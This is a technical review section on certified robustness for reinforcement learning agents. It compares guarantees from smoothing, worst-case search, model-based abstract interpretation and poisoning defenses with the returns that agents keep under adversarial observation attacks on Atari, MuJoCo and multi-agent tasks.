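### What the search certified on Freeway and Pong

On Freeway, RADIAL had the highest certified returns, followed by the convex version of SA-DQN and then its attack version. The table lists the values Wu and colleagues report for particular settings. The last column shows the budget spread evenly over an 84×84 frame.

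| Agent | σ | Per-step l2 budget | Certified return, 200 steps | Shift per pixel, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, convex | 0.005 | 0.001 | 3 | 0.003 |
| RADIAL | 0.75 | 1.2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| RADIAL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1 | 3.6 |
| RADIAL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.6 |
| RADIAL | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.6 |

A per-step l2 budget of 1.2 is large for this literature. It includes every attack that shifts each pixel by up to 3/255, which is three times the shift allowed in the bound-propagation tests. More noise usually helped at large budgets, up to a point. RADIAL's radius for single actions peaked at about 1.6 with σ = 1.0, but its certified return at a budget of 1.2 was higher with σ = 0.75.

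Freeway may be an unusually easy game to certify. The player is a chicken crossing a road, and an agent that always moves up scores points whatever is on the screen. Both versions of SA-DQN and RADIAL kept their clean returns with σ as high as 4.0, four times the full brightness range. Averaging over 10,000 noisy copies may explain part of that, but I expect an agent that reacts closely to traffic would lose more return.

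Wu and colleagues call their bound tight because, over a wide range of budgets, it equalled the return under an attack they ran once from the same starting state. Low scores make such a match easier, and on Freeway both figures are whole numbers between 0 and about 3. On Highway, with heavy noise, a clear gap remained between the bound and the return under attack for RADIAL and CARRL.

On Pong, the convex SA-DQN did best, but no agent had a certified return above zero except with little noise and at small budgets. Pong offers little return to certify, since in one episode that Wu and colleagues illustrate, the agent wins a point about every 80 frames. While the ball is flying away, a tiny perturbation can also change the agent's choice, so the search has to follow all the resulting branches even though few of them matter. Wu and colleagues suggest compressing these stretches into one step.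 They also suggest running an attack first, because finding a low return early lets the search drop more branches.

### Absolute and greedy worst-case reward

Oikarinen and colleagues search without noise, using bound propagation to list the actions an attacker might cause at each step. The list contains every action whose upper bound on the Q-value is at least as high as the largest lower bound among all actions. They follow all of these actions and call the lowest return they find the absolute worst-case reward. If both the agent and the environment are deterministic, this is a true lower bound on the return, because the list includes every action an attacker can cause, though it may also include some that no attacker can.

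Computing the absolute worst-case reward still takes exponential time, so Oikarinen and colleagues propose a shortcut called the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, the evaluator lists the possible actions and takes the one with the lowest ordinary Q-value. This needs only one pass through the episode.

In the three-step game with a budget of 0.04, the attacker can force the agent onto route B at the first step or into the wrong move on route A at the second. The Q-values at the start are 5 for A and 3 for B, because Q-values don't account for later attacks. The greedy evaluator picks B, where no further attack works, so it reports a worst-case return of 3. The true worst case is 1, which the attacker reaches by leaving the first step alone and attacking at the second.

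The greedy figure can be too low as well as too high. Suppose the bounds are loose, the wrong move on route A is actually impossible, and the attacker can't cause route B either. The true worst case is then 5, but the greedy evaluator still reports 3.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two figures on the first 80 steps of Freeway, where the only outcome was whether the agent scored a point. The figures matched in every episode at three of the five budgets. At the other two, they matched in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy figure was too high in the remaining three. This is encouraging, but a single yes-or-no outcome over 80 steps gives an attacker few ways to lead the agent into a later loss that the greedy figure would miss.

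The table lists each agent's clean return, then its greedy figure, with an l-infinity budget of 1/255 and 20 episodes per entry.

| Game | DQN | A3C | SA-DQN, convex | RADIAL-DQN | RADIAL-A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,325.5 / 0 | 1,109 / 0.5 | 1,237.6 / 1,196.5 | 1,349.5 / 1,344.5 | 1,036.5 / 851.5 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | not reported | 30.0 / 30.0 | 33.2 / 33.25 | not reported |
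| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Road Runner | 43,390 / 0 | 34,420 / 0 | 45,870 / 0 | 44,495 / 45,770 | 34,825 / 31,885 |

Some of these entries are certified bounds. SA-DQN had every action certified on Pong and Freeway, so the greedy evaluator had only one possible action at each step, and the worst-case returns of 21 on Pong and 30.0 on Freeway are proved for the episodes tested. RADIAL-DQN had only 89.4% of its Pong actions certified, so its 21 is an estimate.

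RADIAL-DQN's figure for Road Runner is higher than its clean return. The difference is within the sampling error of 20 episodes, but it shows that the figure is not a reliable bound. For the ordinary A3C agent, the figure is too low. In Bank Heist its greedy figure was 0.5, but it kept a return of 1,102.5 under the attack that Oikarinen and colleagues ran. The bounds on an ordinarily trained network are so loose that nearly every action looks possible. For A3C the evaluator also picks the action with the lowest probability, which need not be the most harmful one.

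### Learning the worst case instead of searching for it

The greedy evaluator fails because ordinary Q-values ignore later attacks. Working backwards accounts for them. On route A, the worst outcome from step 2 onwards is 0, so the worst-case value of A is 1, while that of B is 3. The attacker's best choice at the start is therefore A, and the worst-case return is 1.

WocaR-RL, a training method from 2022, teaches a neural network to estimate these worst-case values. The learning target for an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state, which is the lowest estimate among the actions an attacker could cause there. Bound propagation identifies those actions. The agent learns to prefer actions with both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value, without having to train against an attacker.

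WocaR-RL's worst-case calculation would give a valid bound if it used an exact table of every state. It instead uses a network trained on a sample of states, which can overestimate or underestimate the worst-case return by any amount, so the result is not a certified bound. The estimate is useful for training, but a guarantee for the finished agent has to be computed by another method.

### Pushing sets of states through a learned model

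A walking robot's torques can take any value in a range, so its alternative actions can't be listed. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) handles this with CAROL, a method that follows sets of states instead of single trajectories. This requires a description of the environment through which bounds can be computed, which a physics simulator doesn't provide. CAROL therefore trains a neural network to predict the next state and reward, then treats that network as the environment.

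To bound the return over T steps, CAROL draws a starting state and repeats the following calculation.

1. Widen the set of possible states by the attacker's budget, which gives the set of possible observations.
2. Pass the observations through the policy to get the set of possible actions.
3. Pass the states and actions through the model to get the sets of possible next states and rewards, and widen them by an allowance for the model's error.
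4. Add the lowest possible reward to the running total.

The provable return is the average of these totals over many starting states. If the environment is random, each run fixes its random draws in advance and bounds the damage for those draws. This gives the attacker more knowledge than it would have in practice, so the average is conservative.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with an example whose state is a single number, s. The next state is s plus the action, the reward is the same sum, and the agent's action equals its observation. They also add zero-mean random noise, which drops out of the average. From s = 1, two steps without an attack earn 2 + 4 = 6.

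Suppose the attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5. The first action lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the first reward and the next state both lie in [1.5, 2.5]. The second observation and action both lie in [1, 3], so the second reward lies in [2.5, 5.5]. The return is therefore at least 1.5 + 2.5 = 4. The bound is tight because an attacker who always subtracts 0.5 brings the return to exactly 4.

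Plain intervals can become much too wide over longer horizons. In a modified version of the example, the agent's action is the negative of its observation, which steers the state back to zero. After the first step, the true state is always within 0.5 of zero, because the only error left is the attacker's latest shift. Plain intervals don't track the connection between the state and the action that cancels it, so they give a range of width 1 after one step, 3 after two, 7 after three and 1,023 after ten.

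CAROL uses plain intervals during training because they take little compute. For the final certificate, Yang and colleagues switch to CROWN, a tighter method based on straight-line bounds, which would recover the exact answer in this example. With real networks, some looseness remains at every layer and carries over from each time step to the next.

Training penalizes the gap between the ordinary return and the provable one, and the penalty's weight rises whenever the gap exceeds a chosen threshold. In all the experiments, the penalty was computed only one step ahead, so training never directly optimized the long-horizon certificate.

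### What CAROL proves about the real environment

The interval calculation is a proof about the learned model. To carry it over to the true environment, Yang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true worst-case return ≥ R̂ − √(V/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δₑ)ᵀ) × C

R̂ is the provable return averaged over N runs, and V is its variance between runs. The allowance for model error has to cover the model's actual error with probability 1 − δₑ at any state and action. The constant C accounts for the cases where the allowance is too small, and it depends on how sharply the policy, the model and the reward change when their inputs change slightly.

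Both subtractions are substantial. With 25 runs and δ = 0.05, the first removes about 0.9 standard deviations of the provable return. Yang and colleagues set 1 − δₑ to 0.9, so the factor multiplying C in the second is 0.65 for 10 steps and 0.88 for 20. C also grows with the horizon. If a small change in the state grows by a factor of 1.5 per step in the model (an invented value), C is about 64 times as large at 20 steps as at 10. Yang and colleagues plot R̂ as the certified performance, without either subtraction.

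The condition on the model is hard to check because it must hold at every state and action, but Yang and colleagues measure the error on held-out data from episodes they have run. An attacker tries to drive the robot into unusual states, where the model had few training examples and may be much less accurate. If the condition fails in those states, the certificate is not guaranteed to hold for the real robot.

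They also give a version of the bound for discrete actions and deterministic environments. As printed, it subtracts T times the full range of the reward. No return can fall further than that, so the printed bound is vacuous for every agent. It omits a factor of 1 − (1 − δₑ)ᵀ that appears in the proof. If the model is wrong at 1% of state–action pairs, that factor is about 0.1 over 10 steps, and the corrected bound can be useful.

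### CAROL's returns on MuJoCo

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. They computed certificates from 25 starting states for an l-infinity budget of 1/255 per step, and reported them as provable return per step of the horizon. CAROL had better certificates than MBPO, the model-based algorithm it builds on, which sometimes produced no bound. But the certificates became poor at a horizon of 10 steps on Ant, whose observations are large, and 20 steps on HalfCheetah. Episodes on these tasks last up to 1,000 steps, so the proofs cover at most 2% of a full-length episode.

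Assuming a perfect model raised the certified figures but left the pattern mostly unchanged. Even with this assumption, only Walker2d had reasonable certificates over longer horizons. On the other tasks, most of the loss seems to come from the attacker's accumulated influence and loose bounds, not from the allowance for model error.

To compare CAROL with SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, Yang and colleagues trained five separate models on data from random policies and certified every agent on all five. CAROL's certificates were consistently better. The random data is a weakness, though, because a robot that moves at random seldom reaches the states where a trained runner spends its time.

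The attacked returns come from full episodes with much larger budgets. The attack, MAD, looks for the observation that changes the agent's action the most.

| Task | Per-step budget | CAROL, clean | CAROL, attacked | SA-PPO, attacked | RADIAL-PPO, attacked | MBPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,290 | 3,201 | 3,214 | 3,100 | 2,874 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 5,697 | 5,362 | 5,327 | 4,479 | 406 |
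| HalfCheetah | 0.075 | 5,822 | 3,962 | 3,232 | 3,410 | 2,315 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,784 | 3,774 | 4,444 | 3,023 | 3,617 |

These figures can't be used as the upper end of a range that starts at the certificate. The attack budgets are 13 to 19 times as large as the certified one, and the episodes are at least 50 times as long as the horizons where certification failed. MAD is also not the strongest attack. When Zhang and colleagues attacked their own SA-PPO agent on Hopper with a budget of 0.075, its return was 3,443 under MAD and 1,224 under their strongest attack.

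Yang and colleagues describe CAROL as the first framework to guarantee robustness over an episode with continuous states and actions. Policy smoothing had already covered that case, on continuous Mountain Car. Yang and colleagues set that work aside because they think the noise weakens the attacker, but the agent adds the noise, and the attacker can still choose any perturbation within its total budget. CAROL adds a certificate for an agent that acts without noise, under a per-step attack budget.

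### Reachability analysis with known equations

If the equations of a system are known, the same calculation needs no learned model, and the proof applies directly to those equations. Control engineers call this reachability analysis. It usually starts from a box of initial states instead of a single point, and proves that the system stays out of danger or reaches a target region within a fixed time. On CartPole, a proof that the pole stays up for 50 steps from every state in the box would also certify a return of at least 50.

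ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying control systems, has a category for neural controllers. One of its standard problems is a cart on a spring, which the controller steadies by moving a rotating weight. The controller has three hidden layers of 100 units and acts once a second. The task is to prove that all four state variables stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds.

VNN-COMP, its counterpart for neural networks on their own, mostly tests properties of a single pass through a network. Its 2022 problems included controllers for CartPole and Lunar Lander and an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Verifying a network that large is possible because the bounds pass through it only once. Bounds on a controller's behavior over many steps must pass through both the network and the physics at each step, and they widen each time.

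Atari games have no usable equations, and their observations are whole images. The MuJoCo robots follow known physics, but their equations change abruptly when a foot touches the ground. If a range of states includes some where the foot is touching and some where it isn't, the bound has to cover both cases.

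## What can be certified when the attacker targets training data, actions or teammates?

An attacker who can't alter an agent's observations may still be able to tamper with the data it learned from, the actions it takes or the messages it receives from other agents. The budget for these attacks is usually a count, such as ten poisoned recordings or three altered actions, and the attacker may change each item in any way.

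### Poisoned training data and a vote

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on recorded episodes, called trajectories, without letting it interact with the environment. The recordings often come from outside sources, so an attacker may be able to plant some. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on how much adding or removing trajectories can affect an agent that later acts in a clean environment. Its budget K is the number of trajectories the attacker adds or removes, so replacing one counts as 2.

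The defence has three steps.

1. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of 30 or 50 partitions. On Atari, the rule uses the sum of all the pixel values in the trajectory. It looks at nothing else, so a planted trajectory can't move the others around.
2. A separate policy trains on each partition.
3. At every time step the policies vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

Each added or removed trajectory affects one partition and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 36 of 50 policies vote for moving up, 10 for staying put and 4 for moving down (invented figures). Twelve planted trajectories can switch at most 12 votes from moving up to staying put. That leaves 24 against 22, so the agent still moves up, but a thirteenth could produce a tie.

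This proof has no sampling error, but it treats training as a fixed function of the data, so the random seeds have to be fixed too. Even a unanimous vote among 50 policies tolerates at most 25 poisoned trajectories, however large the dataset is. Splitting the data into more partitions raises this limit but leaves each policy with less data.

The table shows results for DQN agents on the driving task Highway and on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout (in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks). Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps on the Atari games and 30 on Highway.

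| Task | Poisoned trajectories tolerated per action, 30 policies | Same, 50 policies | Clean return, 50 policies | Clean return, one policy trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9.9 | 16.8 | 10.95 | 12.00 |
| Highway | 4.4 | 7.2 | 29.05 | 28.90 |
| Breakout | 1.1 | 2.1 | 60.25 | 97.60 |

The Freeway average is two thirds of the ceiling, probably because the policies nearly always agree on moving up. A Breakout agent has to reverse its paddle often, and its policies disagree much more.

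Wu and colleagues also tried pooling the votes from the last four steps, to protect decisions where the vote is close. This raised the average slightly on Freeway, to 17.2. But it cut the clean return from 29.05 to 13.43 on Highway and from 60.25 to 14.95 on Breakout, because pooled votes make an agent slow to change its action.

### From votes to a certified return

COPA bounds the return with a tree search like the one in CROP-LoRE, but ordered by the number of poisoned trajectories. The search also requires a deterministic environment and a fixed starting state. At each state it needs a list of the actions the attacker could cause. Comparing the top action with one rival at a time makes this list too long. Suppose 20 policies split 10, 9 and 1 among three actions, and the attacker controls five of them. The third action trails the first by 9 votes, and five switched votes can close a gap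 of 10, so this comparison keeps the third action on the list. The third action can't win, though, because it would have at most 6 votes and the attacker would have to take nine votes from the other two actions. COPA's rule for the simple vote accounts for this and is exact. For pooled votes, finding the shortest correct list is NP-complete.

The search covers 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout and all 30 of Highway. Without poisoning, the returns with 50 policies over those steps were 4, 2 and 28.31 respectively, so the Atari certificates could guarantee only small returns.

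### Adding noise to training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the partitions with differential privacy. A randomized procedure is differentially private if changing one record in its input barely changes the probability of any outcome. Researchers developed differential privacy to protect personal data, but it also limits the effect of a poisoned record. The training algorithm caps each record's influence on every update to the network, then adds Gaussian noise to the update. Here σ measures the noise in training, and the method adds no noise to the agent's observations. The budget r counts changed trajectories or, in a second version, changed transitions (records of single time steps).

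If the attacker changes r records, the probability of any outcome can rise to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small δ. The number ε grows with r and shrinks with more noise. The mean return after poisoning is then at least

e^(−ε) × (J − bδ)

where J is the mean return without poisoning and b is the highest possible return. With J = 16, b = 30, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 (invented figures), the certified return is about 9.5. The formula needs only a bounded return, so it also covers continuous actions and random environments, which COPA's search can't handle.

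To certify single actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with independent noise and let them vote. If all 50 choose the same action in Freeway, which has three actions, the 99.9% confidence bounds put that action's probability at 0.85 or more and any other action's at 0.15 or less. Ignoring δ, the certificate then holds for ε below about 0.88.

The number of poisoned trajectories an agent can be certified to tolerate depends heavily on how the proof adds up the privacy loss over many training updates. With the standard definition above, DQN agents on Freeway tolerated an average of 0.7 poisoned trajectories per action at σ = 2. With Rényi differential privacy, a variant that bounds the total loss over repeated updates more tightly, they tolerated 58.7.

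The certified return is an average over all the policies that the noisy training could have produced, so it doesn't guarantee the return of any one trained network. The margin for sampling error also looks too small. Liu and colleagues estimate J from 500 episodes, ten from each of the 50 policies, and use the DKW inequality as if all 500 were independent, which gives a margin of about 9% of the return range. But the ten episodes from each policy depend on the same random training run, and counting only 50 independent samples would give a margin of about 28%.

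On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, training with σ = 2 lowered the clean return from 96.47 to 87.0. These look like normalized scores, since other papers report HalfCheetah returns in the thousands. The dataset has 2,000 trajectories.

| Poisoned trajectories | Certified mean return | Return with random rewards planted | Return with reversed rewards planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 48.76 | 79.73 | 68.49 |
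| 400 (20%) | 23.17 | 75.94 | 60.97 |

The certificate allows any change to the poisoned trajectories, while both attacks changed only the rewards.

### What share of the data can an attacker poison?

Liu and colleagues compare the two methods by the share of trajectories an attacker can poison before the guaranteed return falls by half. On Freeway, they report 7.17% for their method and 0.008% for COPA, a roughly 900-fold difference that comes mostly from the size of the datasets. The last column of the table gives each share as a number of trajectories.

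| Game | Method | Trajectories in the dataset | Share tolerated | Number tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | COPA | 121,892 | 0.008% | about 10 |
| Freeway | Differential privacy | 976 | 7.17% | about 70 |
| Breakout | COPA | 209,049 | 0.0075% | about 16 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 3,648 | 2.05% | about 75 |

Liu and colleagues' differential privacy method certifies against about seven times as many poisoned trajectories as COPA on Freeway and about five times as many on Breakout. These ratios understate the gap for replaced trajectories, because COPA counts each replacement as two changes and Liu and colleagues count it as one. On Freeway, COPA's certificate covers 5 replacements and theirs covers 70. COPA's maximum depends on the number of policies, so the percentage of the dataset it covers falls as the dataset grows. COPA's return is for one 400-step episode, while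 Liu and colleagues report a mean over full episodes of 2,000 steps.

The action certificates allow a fairer comparison, since Liu and colleagues retrained COPA in their own setting and compared agents with similar clean returns. On Freeway, COPA tolerated an average of 10.1 poisoned trajectories per action, while the differential privacy method tolerated 58.7. On Breakout the averages were 6.6 for COPA and 7.6 for differential privacy, so the advantage there is small except at the agent's most confident steps, where differential privacy tolerated up to 99 poisoned trajectories and COPA up to 25.

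### Altered actions

An attacker may also change the action after the agent has chosen it. In *ReCePS*, Mu and colleagues measure the attacker's budget with the l0 norm, which here is the number of actions altered in an episode. The defence randomises the agent's actions, so that at each step it takes its preferred action with probability 1 − e and a different one with probability e.

Suppose e is 0.2 on CartPole. If the attacker swaps the preferred action at one step, the chance of pushing left might fall from 80% to 20%. The swap makes any given sequence of pushes at most four times as likely. So if the randomized agent drops the pole in 1% of episodes, one altered action can raise that to at most 4%, two to 16% and three to 64%. To certify a mean return, *ReCePS* measures the change in the distribution of sequences with a Rényi divergence, then uses that divergence in the same optimization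 it applies to altered observations.

On CartPole, Mu and colleagues found that more randomness made the agent more robust to altered actions. The added randomness also makes the agent push the wrong way more often, and at e = 0.5 the attacker can change nothing because the agent is pushing at random.

The argument requires the random choice to come after the attacker's change, so it does not cover an attacker who controls the cart's motor directly. The theorem also assumes that the agent picks among the other actions with equal probability, whereas the agents in the experiments picked the worst one. These rules differ in games with more than two actions but agree in CartPole, which has only two.

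### Teams with altered observations

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act on their own observations and share one reward. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) certifies such teams against an attacker with a per-step l2 budget for each agent's observation. Each agent's policy chooses an action for each of 10,000 noisy copies of its observation, and the agent takes the most frequent choice. The formula for a single agent's certified radius then applies, with action frequencies in place of rescaled Q-values. The team's certified radius is the smallest of its agents' radii.

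Every agent needs its own statistical test at every step, and the chance of at least one error grows with each test. Testing four agents at 99% confidence each gives up to a 4% chance of an error per step. To avoid very strict tests, Mu and colleagues use a procedure that limits the expected share of passes that are false, and they multiply each agent's p-value by its estimated importance to the team. The radius calculation excludes any agent that fails its test, so a certificate for a step may cover only part of the team.

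A tree search certifies the return by following both the most frequent and the second most frequent action wherever an agent fails its test. It gives the lowest return and the perturbation size for which that return holds. The table shows results for two small games, with teams trained by the standard methods VDN and QMIX. Where three values appear, they are for σ = 0.03, 0.06 and 0.1.

| Game | Agents | Method | Certified radius | Certified return | Attacked return |
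|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2 | VDN | 0.0117, 0.0221, 0.0309 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| Checkers | 2 | QMIX | 0.0144, 0.0369, 0.0384 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| Switch | 4 | VDN | 0.0147, 0.284, 0.036 | 19.4, 14.4, 14 | 19.4, 19.4, 14.4 |
| Switch | 4 | QMIX | 0.0173, 0.0233, 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

The radius of 0.284 must be a misprint, probably for 0.0284, because 10,000 samples at σ = 0.06 can't certify more than about 0.2. The certified and attacked returns agree in 10 of the 12 settings, which suggests the bounds are tight. But the QMIX team on Switch earned −20 with or without an attack, so its certificate guarantees only that its poor performance stays the same under attack.

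Two steps in the method weaken the guarantee. First, the importance weight depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the tests harder to pass without changing anything the team does, so the weighted tests no longer have a known error rate. Second, the method limits only the expected share of false certificates, but a certified return requires every certificate along the way to be true.

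The second problem is that the radius can be too large at steps where the search follows two actions. The method checks only that the two together keep at least half of the noisy votes, so they could have 25% each while a third action has 50% and wins. If the two start with 90% of the votes and σ is 0.1, the method gives a radius of 0.128, but a third action can win once the perturbation reaches about 0.085. The reported returns are therefore not fully proved for games with three or more actions.

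### Corrupted messages

Teammates often share information, and an attacker may hack one of them or intercept its messages. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who can rewrite up to C of the N − 1 messages an agent receives at every step, where N is the team size and C is less than half of N − 1. The attacker can write anything, so the defense can't rely on a limit on the size of the change.

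AME trains a policy that sees only k randomly chosen messages at a time. When deployed, the agent runs this policy on every possible set of k messages and takes a majority vote over the resulting actions, or their median if the actions are continuous. For example, suppose five drones each send an agent a coordinate to fly to. If four send 10, 10, 11 and 12 and a hacked one sends 1,000, the average is about 209, while the median is 11.

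The choice of k, the number of messages in each set, limits the attacks the method can withstand. With nine messages, two of them corrupted, 21 of the 36 possible pairs are clean. Only 35 of the 84 possible sets of three are clean, so most sets contain a corrupted message. If four of the nine messages are corrupted, only k = 1 leaves a clean majority. A clean majority is not enough for a vote among discrete actions, because the clean sets may produce different actions while the corrupted ones all produce the same bad action.

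AME checks every set of k messages instead of a random sample, so no sampling error accumulates over an episode. Sun and colleagues give guarantees for both the immediate action and the long-term return. These relate the agent's behaviour under attack to the same k-message policy's performance with honest messages, so a policy that performs badly on k messages gets a poor guarantee. In several multi-agent environments, AME earned much higher returns than the baselines under attack, including attacks that adapted to the agent, but these are measured returns, not certified bounds. The guarantee covers only messages, so it does not apply if the attacker also alters the agent's own observations.

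### A path-finding team that runs without the noise

Smoothing can be impractical. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained teams of four agents to reach their goals on an 8×8 grid without colliding. Each agent sees a 5×5 window with three layers (75 numbers in all) showing obstacles, other agents and a hint towards its goal. Success is the share of agents that arrive within 64 steps.

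Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10 to the observations and taking the most frequent action cut clean success to about 65% for every policy tested. Without the noise, the best policy reached 95.0%. Ahmed therefore deployed the policies without noise and used the certificate only to check how smooth they were, so the deployed team has no certificate. The smoothed version has certified actions, but the study gives no certified return.

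| Training | Clean success | Worst success under attack | Mean certified radius of the smoothed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial training plus a penalty for small radii | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| The same penalty, applied to a copy trained afterwards | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The copy in the last row has the largest radius and is the least useful agent. Its radius is close to the maximum of about 0.22 that 500 samples per state allow, so its actions were almost perfectly stable under noise. But it was trained only on states its teacher had visited, and when it acted on its own it reached states it had not been trained on.

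The certified radii are also far smaller than the changes made by the attacks. The gradient-based attacks changed every number in the window by up to 0.20 or more, and a change of 0.20 in all 75 numbers has an l2 length of 1.73. The mean certified radius is 0.141, about a twelfth of that, which allows a change of only 0.016 per number when spread evenly over the window.

The 2.5% success rate for ordinary PPO is also hard to interpret. Ahmed attributes it to a one-step attack with a budget of 0.20, yet the same policy kept 72.5% success under a ten-step attack with the same budget and five random restarts. The ten-step attack should do at least as much damage, so either it was poorly tuned or the 2.5% comes from a different setting. The ranking of the three main methods was the same under both attacks.

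## How do certified returns compare with returns under attack?

Ahmed's two attacks on the same team showed that an agent's return under attack depends as much on the attack as on the agent. A certified return should therefore be compared with the lowest return that any attack has produced.

### What each attack optimizes

Random noise is the weakest attack. It picks a perturbation at random within the budget and optimizes nothing.

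Gradient attacks use the network's weights to find which way to move each input. *RoAd-RL* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration of these attacks on reinforcement learning agents. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step that moves every input by the full budget in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the observation back whenever it leaves the budget. AutoPGD automatically halves its step size as the attack goes on, so it can succeed with smaller perturbations. Against a DQN, these attacks make the best action look worse or a bad one look better.

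For agents with continuous actions, the maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the observation that moves the agent's action furthest from its normal one. MAD does not take reward into account. A large change in torque might do a walking robot little harm in mid-air, while a small one might trip it as it lands.

Robust Sarsa, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with MAD, adds an estimate of how much harm a changed action does. The attacker watches the agent act and trains its own Q-network on the resulting trajectories. It then uses gradients to find the observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value. The Q-network can be wrong, and the attack still plans only one step at a time.

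A learned adversary can do less damage now in order to do more later. SA-RL trains one as a second agent whose action is the perturbation and whose reward is the negative of the victim's reward. A perfectly trained adversary would reach the worst case, but real training only approximates it. The adversary must also choose a number for every entry of the observation, or 376 numbers per step for Humanoid. In PA-AD, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, a learned agent instead chooses the direction in which to push the victim's action, and FGSM finds a perturbation that pushes it that way.

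### Walking robots under stronger attacks

In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), a different team from the one behind AME, ran four of these attacks on simulated robots. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes at a per-step l-infinity budget of 0.075. S-PPO is Sun, Gao and Weng's own smoothed agent.

| Robot and agent | Clean | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
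| Walker2d, ordinary PPO | 4,301 | 2,806 | 551 | 437 | 275 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,329 | 4,177 | 2,376 | 2,747 | 718 |
| Hopper, ordinary PPO | 3,321 | 2,375 | 834 | 695 | 789 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 2,772 | 2,587 | 1,107 | 1,087 | 1,463 |
| Humanoid, S-PPO | 6,956 | 6,336 | 4,620 | 6,785 | 265 |

On Walker2d, SA-PPO kept 96% of its clean return under MAD and 17% under PA-AD. The Humanoid agent kept at least 66% of its return under three attacks but lost almost all of it under the fourth. SA-RL barely reduced the Humanoid agent's return, perhaps because 376 numbers per step are too many for the attacker to learn to perturb well.

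The order of attack strength holds only roughly. On Hopper, PA-AD reduced SA-PPO's return less than Robust Sarsa did. One S-PPO agent on Walker2d had a higher return under SA-RL (5,010) than with no attacker (4,897), probably because the adversary's training failed.

Results from 2025 make the order even less clear. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports returns on Ant at a larger per-step budget of 0.15, averaged over 20 episodes. Its baseline is SAC, a widely used algorithm for continuous control. The two VALT agents are robust versions of SAC that account for a worst-case attacker when estimating the value of their actions.

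| Attack | Ordinary SAC | VALT-EPS-SAC | VALT-SOFT-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,583 | 6,332 | 6,719 |
| Uniform random noise | 996 | 5,129 | 6,552 |
| MAD | −27 | 5,019 | 5,287 |
| PGD on Q-values | −23 | 1,487 | 2,757 |
| Robust Sarsa | −106 | 3,356 | 3,088 |
| SA-RL, adversary trained with PPO | −725 | 1,738 | 4,281 |
| SA-RL, adversary trained with SAC | −1,953 | 4,710 | 3,808 |
| PA-AD, adversary trained with PPO | −7 | 4,585 | 3,684 |
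| PA-AD, adversary trained with SAC | −1,047 | 4,944 | 5,152 |

Random noise alone reduced the ordinary agent's return by 85%. PGD, which needs no trained adversary, was the most damaging attack on both VALT agents. The effect of the learned attacks also varied a lot with the algorithm used to train the adversary. Under SA-RL, VALT-EPS-SAC's return was 4,710 when the adversary trained with SAC and 1,738 when it trained with PPO.

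One run of a learned attack is therefore weak evidence, and researchers now run thousands. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each method on each robot against 2,328 trained attackers (1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from Robust Sarsa). This takes about 1,382 CPU-hours, or 58 days on one processor core. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports 8,292 CPU-hours per robot for six methods, or the same 1,382 per method, and plays 1,000 episodes per attack.

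Both 2026 papers use the full set of attackers to choose which trained agent to report. This likely makes the result look better than it should, because the chosen agent is the one that happened to resist those particular attackers. Testing the chosen agent against newly trained attackers would remove the bias.

These sweeps don't cover every kind of attack. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an attack whose perturbations are linked from step to step. It also cites Korkmaz's 2023 finding that Atari agents trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL remain vulnerable to perturbations along directions that don't depend on the agent's policy.

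### CROP's bounds under PGD

Wu and colleagues used PGD to attack the agents they had certified. No attacked return fell below the certified bounds, which they take as evidence that the bounds are correct. This evidence is weak because PGD may not find the worst attack. If an agent's true worst-case return is 100 and a faulty proof puts it at 120, an attack that lowers the return only to 150 would not expose the mistake.

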